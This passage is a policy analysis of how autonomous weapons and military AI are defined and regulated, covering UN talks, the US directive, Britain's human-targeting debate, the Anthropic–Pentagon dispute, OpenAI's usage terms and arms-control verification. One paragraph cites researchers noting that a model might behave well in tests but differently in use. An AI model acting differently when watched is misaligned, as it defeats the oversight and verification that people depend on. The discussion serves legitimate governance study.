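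In September 2026 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record that the group understood its final wording to depend on what a system is capable of doing. The group rejected proposals based on the purpose of a system's design. The American directive relies more on intention. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" targets an operator has selected. If a drone's software could choose targets but its owner never meant to use that function, the drone might avoid senior review in the United States and still meet the UN description.

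The table applies both texts to systems like those in earlier sections, as if the United States operated them:

| System | US directive | UN description |
|---|---|---|
| Drone with a module that follows a target the pilot chose | Semi-autonomous, no senior review | Outside, if the software can't choose targets |
| Drone that searches for any propane tank | Autonomous, senior review | Inside |
| Patriot in automatic mode, with a crew supervising | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review when it defends a base | Inside |
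| Unarmed drone running an agent | Outside | Outside |
| Model in a data centre that recommends targets | Unclear if it isn't part of a weapon system | Unclear, because it may not be integrated with a weapon |

A definition based on capability covers the software, but it also makes a weapon's legal status easy to change. Ten thousand drones with simple tracking modules could become autonomous weapons overnight if their owner sent them software that picks its own targets. An inspector could not detect the change by counting the drones.

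### What the November conference agreed

The experts adopted their final report by consensus in September 2026. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But the group also reported that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text. The final version no longer referred to the design and development of these weapons, or to their predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

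Those deletions concern the agent more than the weapon, because a trained model is much harder to predict or trace than a shell. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, records the chair telling a later meeting that the report still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. That requirement keeps part of the idea but gives engineers less to measure.

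At the same meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions because existing law already applies to weapons that use AI. It wanted each state to choose its own form of human control, and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that the laws of war are meant to prevent. Turkey, which also opposes a treaty, had said in the earlier session that human control shouldn't mean constant direct control, and that states shouldn't have to share source code or training data. Austria argued that another round of discussion would settle nothing and that states should start negotiating. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them members of the convention. Britain and China supported further work under the convention but didn't call for a treaty at that meeting.

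The ICRC wants two bans. One would cover weapons whose effects nobody can predict well enough, so whether a weapon is banned would depend on its software as well as its hardware. The other, which ICRC (2026) recommends for any future treaty, would cover autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. This second ban would be simpler to apply because it depends on the target, not on how well a model works. But the same recognition software could often find either a truck or its driver, so inspectors would still need to know what the owner had set it to detect.

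The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on binding rules. Early on 21 November, the conference instead gave the experts two more years to develop an international instrument, which may or may not be binding. The conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reported that Russia's opposition had weakened the outcome.

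Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Campaigners were much less pleased. The physicist Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that states had merely agreed to talk for a fourteenth year. Both reactions are reasonable, because a shared description of the weapons would make a treaty easier to write but doesn't oblige any army to change its drones. The convention also works by consensus, so a few states can block binding rules again in 2028.

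### Britain and the human choice of targets

While diplomats were discussing human control, some armed forces were weighing whether to reduce it. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in June that British defence officials were considering a proposal to lift the requirement that people always choose targets. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." Other NATO countries were having similar debates.

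The best argument for the change is that an enemy may be able to jam a drone's radio link. A drone that has to wait for a person to choose its target may then be useless, and the army may fire artillery at the area instead. A drone that could recognise a tank might do less harm to civilians than the shells. The official's argument is weaker, because an opponent's disregard for human control is not evidence that British software can tell a tank from a tractor.

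A senior American special operations officer said troops had to be careful that AI "will deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered." A government could partly address this concern by allowing software to choose targets only in areas without civilians, such as the open sea.

The December 2025 UN draft wouldn't necessarily prevent Britain from dropping its requirement. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and suggests limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. A commander could set all of these limits and still let the software choose each target. Dropping the British requirement would turn some semi-autonomous weapons into autonomous ones without changing their warheads or airframes.

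### Terms attached to the model

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about rules for a model, regardless of which machine it might control. At the end of February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to label Anthropic a supply chain risk because it wouldn't give the military unrestricted access to its models. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* compares the two companies' positions.

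Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that the most advanced models weren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though he said such weapons might prove critical for national defence. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability. Anthropic also reportedly entered the Pentagon's $100 million competition for voice-controlled drone swarms, so it doesn't reject all work on autonomous weapons. Its objection is close to the distinct-hazard view, because it concerns faults the model would have in any weapon.

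The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. The case for this is that elected governments and their commanders are accountable for the use of force and a private supplier isn't, and that a supplier able to veto a use might do so in the middle of a war. Anthropic could reply that a manufacturer is usually free to say what its product can't safely do. Both arguments have merit, but the argument for the Pentagon's position is about who should decide, and it doesn't rebut Amodei's claim that the models are unreliable.

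OpenAI's published terms forbid the Pentagon from using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. They also keep the models in data centres and off "edge devices", the computers on board drones or other machines. OpenAI reasons that a fully autonomous weapon needs its model on board, because an enemy can cut the connection to a data centre. OpenAI also plans to use classifiers, programs that check how people are using its models.

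The ban on edge devices does prevent a weapon from carrying an OpenAI model beyond the reach of its operators. It also lets the company update the model or shut off access, which it couldn't do with a copy on a captured drone. But Anthropic argued that the distinction between data centre and weapon is a matter of degree, because armies will keep drones connected to the most powerful models for as long as they can. In Scout AI's demonstration, a large model made the plan and smaller ones flew the drones. If the large model had been in a data centre, the ban on edge devices wouldn't have affected it, even though it was directing the attack. Only the broader ban on directing autonomous weapons would have applied, and "directing" is open to interpretation.

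The promise of human control is also limited, because OpenAI's terms require it only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy does. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment but not a person's approval of each target, so an attack could comply with the directive and OpenAI's terms without anyone having chosen what to hit. One anonymous source familiar with the negotiations told The Verge that classifiers couldn't confirm whether a person had reviewed a strike, and that OpenAI couldn't use them to block an action the government considered legal, but outsiders haven't seen the full contract. A few days after the announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the company doesn't get to make operational decisions about how the Pentagon uses its technology.

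Washington's later order to suspend non-Americans' access to Anthropic's most advanced models also applied to the software itself, regardless of any weapon.

### The case for nuclear-style arms control

Contracts with American companies can't bind other countries' armies. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that rival states should negotiate limits on military AI as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons. They work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States but speak for themselves. Horowitz and Kahn reach nearly the opposite conclusion, rejecting nuclear non-proliferation as a model for governing AI.

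Fujimoto and Benz base their case on past arms control between enemies, which depended on inspection to succeed. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which they say looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. The measurement worked because it detected the difference that mattered and both sides could check it.

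No instrument does this for a trained model. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of an approved model's file and compare it later. This would show whether the file had changed, but not whether the change made the weapon more dangerous. They would also need to know that the army was running that file after they left. Fujimoto and Benz add that a model might behave well in tests but differently in use, and that methods for examining a model's internal workings are too immature to settle a dispute between rivals.

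Fujimoto and Benz concede that biological weapons are a discouraging precedent. The 1972 ban on them still has no formal verification system, partly because so many companies and laboratories can do the relevant work and most of it has peaceful uses. AI is probably harder to inspect, since software is intangible and changes quickly. Critics of arms control also warn that inspections can reveal weaknesses to an enemy. Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for a full agreement, but see a use for confidence-building measures, through which states share information about their systems without agreeing to limits.

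One of their more specific proposals is to monitor the computing power that armies use to develop AI. They suspect that computing power predicts danger better in military AI than in AI generally, but call this a hypothesis and propose research to test it. Like chip controls, monitoring would work better for models that plan campaigns than for the small ones that guide drones. Their most practical suggestion may be that each state insist that its rivals keep people in control, since one side's unpredictable system endangers everyone. The 2024 US-China statement on nuclear weapons was a small step of this kind.

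### What platform rules catch and miss

Rules on weapons work well for limits that apply no matter who or what controls the weapon, such as a fixed boundary that the software can't override. A state can enforce a limit on explosives even if it knows nothing about AI.

Laws and treaties that regulate weapons work less well when only the controller changes. Retraining can cause a drone to make new errors, and an update can give it new targets. Directive 3000.09 captures more of these changes than a simple count of weapons would, because it covers algorithms and target sets. But each military service initially decides whether its own changes are substantial, and it usually has a reason to want the weapon in use soon.

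Another gap appears when several machines use the same model. The directive requires approval for weapon systems, not models, so a program that moves from a reconnaissance drone to an armed one needs a review of the armed drone. That is sensible, because software that works in one vehicle can fail in another, as it did when Ariane 5 reused code from Ariane 4. But suppose six approved weapons share a recognition model and one of them begins to attack ambulances. The directive makes the owner of each weapon responsible for monitoring it, but does not explicitly require the approval of the other five to be reconsidered.

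Car regulators already deal with shared defects more directly. After one Waymo robotaxi drove into floodwater, the recall covered every vehicle with the same defect. A defence ministry could likewise record which version of a model each weapon runs and review all the weapons running that version when one fails. The record would help the government that keeps it, but a rival couldn't check it without access to the software, and Turkey has already said states shouldn't have to share that.
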